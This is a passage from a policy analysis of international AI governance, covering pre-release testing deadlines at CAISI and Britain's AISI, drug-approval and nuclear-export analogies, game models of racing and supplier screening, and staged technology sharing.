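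A larger team could make up for part of the lost time, but CAISI is small. It received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI research and measurement, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including a government loan. It estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year.

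CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements, or about two a month. A budget of $15 million a year would leave around $650,000 for each, even if CAISI did nothing else. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) contains a plan to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

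The centre also became less open and less stable during the year. On 26 June, US senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The centre had a new director in May, but by November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

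Some of the centre's joint work still appeared. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, which uses the centre's new initials, describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and used to test about 30 models. Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them, which is a good reason to withhold questions but not results.

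Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI could not test before release, but that AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In September the White House asked that American testers go first, which makes time a problem for Britain's AISI even when it gets a model. If a company plans to release a model 40 days after finishing it and the US government uses 30 of them, AISI has ten left. To give both institutes 30 days, the company would have to delay the release by 20 days or let them test at the same time.

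### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Nobody has measured how deadlines affect the evaluation of AI, but researchers have studied how they affect the evaluation of medicines. Since 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency has promised in return to decide on most applications by a fixed date. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

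Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14 per cent of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

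FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted he and his co-authors had left out four or five warnings, but said the FDA's own records also had gaps. His corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. The difference between the percentages would rarely arise by chance, but reclassifying a handful of drugs could change it considerably. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Reviewers probably take longer over an application with worrying data, so risky drugs could end up being approved near the deadline and cause problems later regardless of the timetable.

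Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study had errors in its data and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a reputation to defend, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA.

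Some of the best evidence comes from deadlines not set by law. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea and found that 18.64 per cent fell in December, more than twice the 8.3 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these busy periods had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was clearest among the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

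This study does not depend on the disputed FDA deadlines, although companies may still submit different kinds of drugs at different times of year. Together, the studies leave little doubt that deadlines cause decisions to cluster at the last minute. Some of these decisions are probably worse as a result, but nobody knows how much worse.

An early-access term could put an AI evaluator under more pressure than the FDA faces. No law forces the FDA to meet its target date, and a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. But a company in the American AI framework can release its model on day 31 whatever the testers have found. The FDA also spent about $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, more than 40 times CAISI's 2026 funding.

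Speed does not always reduce safety, however. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a brief from ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation, cites an economics study of the FDA's newer procedures as evidence that regulators can approve drugs faster without approving more dangerous ones. Better procedures can save the time that a stricter deadline would have cut from testing.

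### Two vaccines and the race to be first

Russia and Britain both wanted an early Covid-19 vaccine, and both governments took pride in being first. Russia registered Sputnik V in August 2020, before its large trial began. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December, after a trial with more than 43,000 participants showed that it worked.

| | Sputnik V in Russia | Pfizer-BioNTech in Britain |
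|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | 11 August 2020 | 2 December 2020 |
| People in trials supporting the decision | 76 | more than 43,000 |
| Start of the large trial | September 2020 | July 2020 |
| Efficacy in the large trial | 92%, published in February 2021 | 95%, announced in November 2020 |
| Start of mass vaccination | early December 2020 | 8 December 2020 |

The British regulator saved time with a rolling review. Companies normally submit all their data when their trials end, but in a rolling review the regulator reads each part as it arrives, so only the last results are left to read at the end. Britain also used an emergency power to authorise supply of the vaccine temporarily. The European Medicines Agency defended its own, longer procedure as more appropriate and approved the vaccine 19 days after Britain. Both regulators relied mainly on the same large trial, so Britain did not gain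 its lead by accepting a smaller trial.

Russia registered the first vaccine in August but started mass vaccination only days before Britain. Registering first brought prestige and perhaps earlier export orders, but it protected few Russians sooner. Sputnik V turned out to be effective, though that does not justify the August decision. Nobody could have known that the vaccine worked from a trial of 76 volunteers, since many vaccines that do well in small trials fail in large ones.

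A state can come first without lowering its standard of evidence if it evaluates while development continues. For AI, this would mean giving evaluators unfinished versions of a model during training, so that they could prepare their tests and find some of the weaknesses before the final version existed. But a model keeps changing during training, unlike the vaccine in Pfizer's last trial, which was the same one that people later received. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the most important tests on the finished model.

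### When a rival can hide its progress

Testing before release does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* how keeping such a model secret can break an agreement to slow down. Their theoretical model has two firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from zero to one. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger until one firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, which creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

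If both firms develop at speed g, they stay safe, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Racing means that both go at full speed. The result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the growth in profits that a firm gains by speeding up. If the risk has a single value, λ, whenever capability is ahead of safety, the limits are:

- λ below (1 − g)(α − β): the firms cannot keep up pacing, because both earn more by racing even though it may end in disaster.
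- λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α: pacing and racing are both equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- λ above (1 − g)α: pacing remains an equilibrium, but unlimited racing does not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

The lower limit contains α − β because both firms speed up and partly cancel each other's gains. The upper limit contains only α because it concerns one firm's decision when the other races anyway. If safety knowledge improves at half of full speed, and α is 20 per cent a year and β is 10 per cent, then the lower limit is a risk of 5 per cent a year and the upper limit is 10 per cent.

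In the middle range, a firm holds back because its rival would respond to racing by racing too. This threat works only if the rival notices, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that cheats gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. It keeps this lead because both firms develop at the same speed once the rival reacts.

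The table applies their formula to the example above, with firms that discount future profits by 30 per cent a year.

| Risk of disaster per year | Longest delay at which pacing still holds |
|---|---|
| 4% | none, because pacing fails even without a delay |
| 6% | about 10 months |
| 7% | about 2 years |
| 8% | about 3½ years |
| 9% | about 6 years |
| 11% | any delay |

The example's inputs are invented, and AI may move much faster than they imply. If every rate were four times as high, the tolerable delays would be a quarter as long, so ten months would become two and a half. The numbers are less informative than the pattern, which is that the less dangerous a race is, the sooner each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

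An evaluator who works inside a firm and reports on its unreleased models could shorten the time the firm can hide them from a rival. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, which tests frontier models, as an example. At a risk of 7 per cent, two firms that can each hide a model for 30 months would race, but they could keep to the slower pace if evaluators reported every three months. A firm might benefit from accepting such an evaluator voluntarily, because its rival would then have less reason to suspect it and speed up.

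However, an evaluator's report can reassure a rival only if the rival sees it. A confidential report to the firm's own government, as under the American framework, may make the model safer but does not reassure a competitor in another country. An evaluator also does not help when the risk is below the lower limit. In the middle range, the firms may still race because each expects the other to. In the earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities could even speed up a race between close rivals. That model differs in that states choose a level of safety once, while these firms can respond to each other.

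The model also assumes that both firms know how far safety knowledge has advanced. In practice, evaluators try to find this out, and two governments could easily disagree about it. One would then see the other's normal progress as cheating. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits. A government that also counted deaths and damage in its own country would find it easier to keep to the slower pace.

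### Repairing the four weak points

The simplest remedy for a short deadline is a minimum testing period. An agreement could replace "up to 30 days" with "at least 30 days" and restart the period if the developer changes the model substantially. Testers tend to leave decisions until the end of the period, so they should also be able to extend it when they find something serious. Requiring the minimum for every small update would waste effort, so the rule would need a threshold for when it applies, covering biological as well as cyber capabilities.

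Cohen and colleagues also suggest spreading drug approvals more evenly over time and reviewing some of the drugs from busy periods again before final approval. Both measures could work for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026, and a small institute that receives two companies' models in the same week has to rush its evaluations of both. A second review after release would give it another chance to catch what it missed.

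A shared international evaluator would prevent a company from choosing the quickest national evaluator, and would give every member the same results on the same day. It would also be an attractive target for spies, and the United States would probably hesitate to give a model without safeguards to an organisation with Chinese staff. An evaluator shared only by allies would be easier to set up, but it would not ease the rivalry with China.

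If states recognised each other's tests, a model would not have to wait for one institute after another. But without a common standard, recognition would worsen the problem of the quickest evaluator, since a model that passed the weakest test could enter every market. States would have to agree on a minimum set of tests and share the detailed results. The common evaluation framework in the Paris Call could become such a standard, but the United States has not signed the Call.

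A rule against deploying a model before its evaluation results are in would close the last gap. The rule would have to cover use inside the company and by the company's own government, or a state could treat "internal use" as a form of priority deployment. It would also need to protect against an evaluator who never finishes, such as a rival's institute that deliberately delays a competitor's model. A deadline for the results would help, as long as missing it led to a public explanation and a short extension rather than automatic approval.

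A state that adopts any of these rules alone falls behind by however many weeks the rule adds, but if all the states adopt the same rule, their order stays the same. A state that believes it is ahead may therefore agree to a common rule that it would never adopt alone. A state that is behind might agree too, unless it hopes to overtake the others by skipping the tests.

### What a week of waiting costs

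Nobody benefits from a product while it is being tested. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, makes this point about the FDA. A strict regulator may deprive patients of useful treatments and discourage companies from developing new ones, while a lax one lets dangerous drugs onto the market. In December 2020, when Covid-19 was killing more than ten thousand people a day worldwide, delaying a vaccine by a few weeks could lead to many deaths. Delaying a model that finds software flaws leaves systems exposed to attack for longer.

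This is an argument for stopping tests at the right time, and the right time can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and testers have a 20 per cent chance each week of finding it if it is there. Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as

chance that the flaw is still there × 20% × harm it would cause > benefit of using the model one week sooner

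Each week that testers find nothing makes a remaining flaw less likely, so another week of testing is worth less. Testing should last four weeks if the harm from a missed flaw would equal the benefit of 100 weeks' use, and nine weeks if it would equal the benefit of 300.

Rivalry distorts this calculation in two ways. Suppose the harm of 300 falls equally on three countries, and the government making the decision counts only its own third. It will stop testing after four weeks, although nine would be best for all three. If it also fears losing a lead over a rival, using the model a week sooner seems more beneficial, so it will stop even earlier. If that benefit seems twice as large, even the first week of testing brings no net gain, and the government will not test at all.

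Waiting leaves a hospital or a power company without a defensive tool it needs. But some of what a government loses by waiting is only its lead over a neighbour, and the neighbour gains as much as the government loses. Governments that agree on a testing period for all members should therefore weigh the delay in protecting hospitals and power companies, but not the lost lead.

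## How competition between suppliers weakens the screening of recipients

Screening is meant to keep a company from giving a model to the wrong customer, which can happen even after months of testing. Customers can bargain over screening, unlike test results, because they can go to another supplier if they dislike the first one's questions.

### Four checks and who makes them

Suppose a country's energy ministry asks for a model that finds flaws in the software of power stations. The supplier would want to check four things:

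- Identity: is the applicant really the ministry, and which staff and contractors will use the model?
- Intended use: will they look for flaws in their own power stations or in a neighbour's?
- Security: could a spy or a criminal get hold of the ministry's logins, or of the model itself?
- Onward transfer: will the ministry pass the model, or what it finds, to the army, a company or another state?

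A supplier can probably confirm the identity of a ministry applying for access within days. Checking that the ministry doesn't transfer that access to others is harder, because it may not keep the promises in its application, so the supplier has to monitor it for as long as the access lasts.

In 2026 American companies did most of the screening of recipients themselves, and the US government sometimes overruled them. No international body is known to screen the recipients of AI models, so an agreement with an early-access term would have to settle whose check decides who gets access. If approval from any one member's supplier is enough, the least demanding supplier sets the standard for all of them.

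### Why deeper access needs stricter checks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the RUSI report that contains the Access–Risk Matrix, is the most useful guide to how much checking a recipient needs. It distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an outsider can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings or the right to fine-tune it (train it further on the outsider's own data). White-box access gives the outsider full access to the model, including its weights.

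They also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "low" means the access helps only indirectly, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Risk | Sending requests | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | medium | high | medium |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | high |
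| Getting round safeguards | high | medium | high |
| Harmful use | medium | medium | high |
| Accidental leaks | low | high | medium |
| Access that outlasts permission | medium | – | high |

The right to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, but even the right to send it requests carries some risk. An outsider can send a very large number of requests and train a copy on the answers, a method known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

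Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and describe the ratings as indicative. Google supported the work. The ratings cover testing by companies and independent researchers, but not by government regulators. A state recipient may be riskier than a small testing firm because its intelligence service may have its own plans for the model.

The proposed controls include vetting the people who get access, assessing the recipient's security beforehand, making logins expire automatically and contractually forbidding distillation. Each delays or restricts the recipient, so a competing supplier could attract the recipient by dropping any of them. Or a competitor could keep its checks unchanged but offer deeper access, such as the right to fine-tune, which would also raise the risk.

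### A leak through a contractor

The clearest public case of failed screening in 2026 came in April, within weeks of the launch of Mythos Preview, when Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model without permission. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and said it had found no breach of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. One person involved had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, which relays Bloomberg's report. The group reportedly wanted to try the model out and had no interest in attacking anyone.

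If that account is right, the failure was in onward transfer, because someone with permission helped people without it. Anthropic was turning applicants away at the time, so competition does not explain the failure. The case shows that onward transfer is hard to control even for a supplier under no pressure to relax its checks, and every additional recipient brings its own contractors.

### What the White House decides

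Later that month the White House opposed a plan by Anthropic to admit about 70 more organisations. Security was one reason, but some officials also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve them all without hampering the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The refusal looked like screening but was partly meant to protect the government's own access. About a month later, after consulting the government, Anthropic admitted twice as many organisations as it had proposed in April.

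OpenAI restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. In a statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that their participation "has been shared with the government". Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI's statement shows only that officials knew who they were. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

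The strongest claim is CNBC's report of 17 July that the administration was dictating which companies could have the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' copy of that report, cites one unnamed person who says that future releases to selected partners will need explicit government approval of each partner. It also says that Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of admitting companies. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relies on the same CNBC report, so it is not independent confirmation.

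The government asked OpenAI to limit a release, and the Commerce Department listed approved recipients of Mythos 5 in June. Nobody has confirmed that companies have needed permission for each recipient since July. Whether they have may not matter much in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, sees the June order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer.

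The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal reflects risk, politics or commerce. Larger companies know more about it because the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The US government can also reverse its decisions about an ally's access. In October it dropped its request that American companies keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US testers had finished, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would again test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's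 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The same government also wants to sell AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump created a programme to export complete AI systems to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the June controls undercut it. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting access put the American strategy for winning the AI race at risk (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model in July, Sacks, who was worried about losing customers to a supplier that screened them less, added that the rest of the world would not play by American rules.

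### A game between two suppliers

Suppose two states, A and B, compete to supply an AI model to a third. The deal is worth 10 to the winner, in money and influence. Each supplier can screen the buyer strictly or lightly. The buyer chooses the supplier with lighter screening, or picks at random if both screen the same way. A lightly screened sale makes misuse more likely, which lowers each supplier's payoff by 2 on average, whichever of them made the sale. The table gives A's payoff first, and the numbers are invented.

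| | B screens strictly | B screens lightly |
|---|---|---|
| A screens strictly | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A screens lightly | 8, −2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by screening lightly, and the same is true for B. Both therefore screen lightly and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had screened strictly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A buyer can bring this about without intending any harm, just by telling each supplier that the other is more flexible, whether or not that is true.

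A supplier without a competitor would screen strictly, because it would win the deal anyway and earn 10 instead of 8. Two competing suppliers might also both screen strictly if misuse would be very harmful to them. If a lightly screened sale reduced each one's payoff by 6, a supplier that undercut a strict competitor would get 4 instead of 5. But they would have to trust each other, because a supplier that expected the other to screen lightly would do the same, to get −1 instead of −6.

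Repeated dealing can create that trust. Suppose the cost is 2 again and each deal has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. Both suppliers screen strictly until one discovers that the other has not, and both screen lightly from then on. A supplier does not gain overall by undercutting if the other finds out within four deals. If it takes five or more, the early gains outweigh the later losses. Screening terms are usually confidential, so a supplier may take a long time to find out.

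A shared rule with a penalty also changes the result. A penalty above 3 stops a supplier from undercutting a strict competitor, because 8 minus the penalty is then less than 5. A supplier whose competitor screens lightly will screen strictly only if the penalty is above 5. Agreeing on strict screening before the suppliers start to undercut each other therefore takes a smaller penalty than restoring it afterwards.

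The White House could enforce such a rule among American companies, so that a customer refused by one could not simply turn to another. No such arrangement was in place in May, when OpenAI offered the EU a model after Anthropic had refused. No public case from 2026 shows a supplier relaxing its checks to win a customer, so the best evidence comes from nuclear exports.

### Reactors as gifts to allies

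After the Second World War, American law kept nuclear technology secret even from Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing the technology for peaceful uses, in what became known as Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union began offering reactors to its allies in 1955.

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, 2019) attributes this generosity to rivalry between the blocs. Each superpower shared technology to attract and keep followers who might otherwise have turned to the other. Yugoslavia, which belonged to neither bloc, eventually got research reactors from both.

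This is good evidence that rivalry makes suppliers offer more, but weaker evidence that it makes them ask for less. Early Soviet agreements had few written conditions, but American ones gave the United States rights of inspection. A leading state might likewise respond to a Chinese offer by giving an ally better AI models without relaxing its conditions.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that when nuclear suppliers have no cartel, each new supplier increases competition, and buyers can play them off against one another. In her account, the great powers try to limit the trade, and they succeed most when one of them dominates the world and least when there are several. Intense rivalry among them weakens controls further, while cooperation tightens them.

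### West Germany, Brazil and the suppliers' club

Brazil bought its first nuclear power station from the American company Westinghouse. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors. It also refused to sell Brazil the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both technologies have civilian uses but can also provide material for a bomb.

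In June 1975, West Germany agreed to supply both technologies, along with up to eight reactors, and went ahead despite American protests. It kept some screening by insisting on international inspections of what it sold. But Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could keep its other facilities closed to inspectors.

The deal fits the supplier game, but it did less damage than its critics feared. By the early 2000s Brazil had completed only one of the eight reactors, and the German enrichment method never worked on an industrial scale. Brazil's military enriched uranium in a secret programme, but it used a different method.

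The suppliers had already begun to coordinate by the time of the Brazilian deal. India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, started secret talks in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, asked buyers to promise peaceful use, accept inspections, provide physical protection and limit resale. An AI supplier would make similar checks on use, security and onward transfer. By 1978, France and West Germany had also announced that they would stop exporting reprocessing plants.

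The most encouraging part of this history for AI is that the two main members cooperated even though they were enemies and the guidelines are not legally binding. They did so because the same few suppliers dealt with each other repeatedly in the market and none wanted to arm a new nuclear power.

From 1992 the group's members required inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, but in September 2008 they made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had lobbied hard for the exception because it wanted India as a partner. France signed a nuclear agreement with India that same month, before the United States did. In 2010 China's plan to build two more reactors in Pakistan became public. China said an older agreement covered them, but other members disputed this.

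The most powerful member pushed to relax the rule for India, a country it wanted to win over. Supporters of the exception could point out that India opened more of its civilian reactors to inspectors in return. A leading AI state could similarly push to exempt an ally that fails a common security check.

### Strict terms that held

The Soviet Union made its Eastern European customers return their used nuclear fuel so that they could not extract plutonium from it. These countries had no other supplier, and the game predicts strict terms in that case.

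South Korea had arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 under American pressure. The United States was its military protector as well as its main nuclear supplier, so South Korea stood to lose much more than a reactor contract if it refused. Many of the allies that want American AI models are similarly dependent on the United States, so Washington may be able to insist on strict screening even if a competing supplier does not.

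The United Arab Emirates accepted even stricter terms in 2009, when it promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. It then bought its reactors from a South Korean consortium. The UAE apparently valued American cooperation and a reputation for good behaviour more than the freedom to enrich and reprocess. The Korean design also contained American technology, which gave the United States influence over a sale that an American company had lost. The United States could have similar influence over a foreign AI company's sales if that company depends on American chips.

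### Does civilian aid spread weapons?

Screening matters more when the wrong recipient could do serious harm with what it gets. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states receiving more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. On this view, even a harmless-looking reactor is risky, because engineers gain expertise from it and a bomb becomes easier to attempt. Trager (2022) reports in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some critics make a broader claim: sharing peaceful technology in return for restraint led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

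Others doubt that civilian aid is the cause. A state that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, which could produce the same pattern. Matthew Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) that the main danger is sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give a state more to lose from sanctions.

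The disagreement is mostly about ordinary reactors, since few people doubt that a reprocessing plant is dangerous if the wrong state has one. For AI, this suggests applying the strictest checks to weights, fine-tuning rights and models without safeguards. But the distinction between ordinary and dangerous technology is less clear for AI than for nuclear power, where a reactor never becomes a reprocessing plant, because the next update can turn an ordinary coding model into a hacking tool.

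### A rule against undercutting

Export-control groups have rules to discourage buyers from turning to another supplier after being refused. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member that refuses to sell certain dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, informs the other members, who then consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. The Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a similar rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, is weaker, because members that make sales another member has refused only have to report some of them, and only afterwards.

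Such a rule would help with AI for the reason the game suggests. Suppliers would learn of an undercut refusal after one deal instead of five, and a buyer could no longer bluff about what a competitor had offered. But the rule would need careful limits:

- It should cover only refusals based on risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's expansion in April partly because of scarce computing power, which is no reason for OpenAI to turn the same applicants away.
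- Governments should run it. Competing companies that agreed among themselves not to serve a customer could break competition law.
- Refusals should come with reasons and expire, perhaps after six months, unless the supplier renews them. Otherwise a state could use them to punish an ally or keep a competitor out of a market.
- Members would have to define an "essentially identical" sale. Engineers can compare two centrifuges by their specifications, but two AI models may differ in many abilities and change every few weeks. Comparing results on an agreed set of tests would probably work better than comparing size or computing power.

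A supplier outside the rule is a harder problem. If it screens lightly and has an equally good model, members lose the deal and still suffer their share of any misuse. An agreement among American allies would therefore do little about a customer willing to buy from China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, included the Soviet Union from the start.

### What copying changes

A reactor takes years to build and needs regular deliveries of fuel, which inspectors can count and the supplier can stop. A model's weights are a file that a recipient can copy in hours, and nobody can count the copies. Nuclear designs have leaked too. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge plans from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years to build the machines. Trager discusses autonomous weapons, whose software spreads more easily than their hardware. He argues that once a powerful state lets such technology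 spread, reversing the spread may be much harder than preventing it would have been.

Competition between suppliers adds recipients as well as lowering the screening standard for each, and a single leak is enough to give a model's weights to people no supplier has screened. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. If each recipient of a model's weights had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent with 50 recipients and 87 per cent with 200.

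A supplier that keeps the weights and offers only an interface has more control, but a buyer will accept its checks only if their burden is no greater than the model's advantage over the next best one. Suppose a ministry values a closed frontier model at 10 and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download without checks, at 7. It will accept checks whose burden, in time and lost freedom, it rates at 3 or less. If a better open model raises the 7 to 9, that limit falls to 1. The four to seven months by which open models lag behind closed ones therefore limit how strictly a supplier can screen.

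A ministry that dislikes every offer can also support a domestic model. Building one would take much longer than downloading an open model, but each unexplained refusal by a supplier makes it more attractive. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, points to other countries' growing ambitions for their own AI and their frustration with American suppliers.

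States with the best models may still have a common interest in keeping them scarce. For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests authorising a few states to develop them, which would give those states a reason to stop the weapons spreading. The United States and China could have a similar reason to limit access to the most dangerous AI models. But an agreement on recipients would achieve little if either country's companies could publish the weights of an equivalent model. A rule against undercutting would therefore have to treat publishing the weights as a sale to every applicant that any member had refused.

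## Staged access: releasing technology in steps in return for restraint

A supplier that is unsure about a recipient can release a technology in steps and watch what the recipient does with it. In return, the recipient usually gives something up, such as a dangerous line of research, and it receives the next part only if it has kept its promise. The exchange has to be self-enforcing, so it lasts only as long as each state expects to gain more from the next step than from stopping.

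### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models this kind of exchange. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work. In the model, a leader and a laggard decide in every period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery, an accident that harms both states, or both. Each discovery is useful in itself, and each new one by the state in front also has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. After that, the winner gains and the loser suffers permanently.

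The two states can make a deal instead of racing:

1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself.
4. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, the deal ends for good and both states race.

The leader is then certain to arrive first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is trying out new technology and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested. States in the model don't separately choose how much effort to put into safety, but Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would also feel less pressure to neglect it.

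The leader keeps sharing because the laggard can go back to racing if the sharing stops. The leader would like to stop, but the knowledge it has already shared keeps the laggard close enough to be dangerous.

### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

One example in the paper assumes that research costs a state 1 per period and brings a discovery 40 per cent of the time. A discovery that only one state has earns it 0.9 per period, and a shared one earns each state 0.45. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Together with the paper's assumptions about accidents and discounting, this gives the following payoffs from keeping the deal, compared with racing:

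| Laggard is behind by | Its chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | −4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

Both sides accept the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard refuses because it still has a good chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

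Higher stakes make the leader more willing to share here. If the loser lost only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would refuse to share, whatever the size of the gap. In the basic race models, by contrast, a worse outcome for the loser increases the danger.

The gap between the leader and the laggard does not always need an upper limit. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a distant laggard drops out on its own. If accidents do enough harm, the leader shares its technology even with a distant laggard to keep it from causing one. But if ordinary discoveries are very valuable, no gap works, because both states want to do research in any case.

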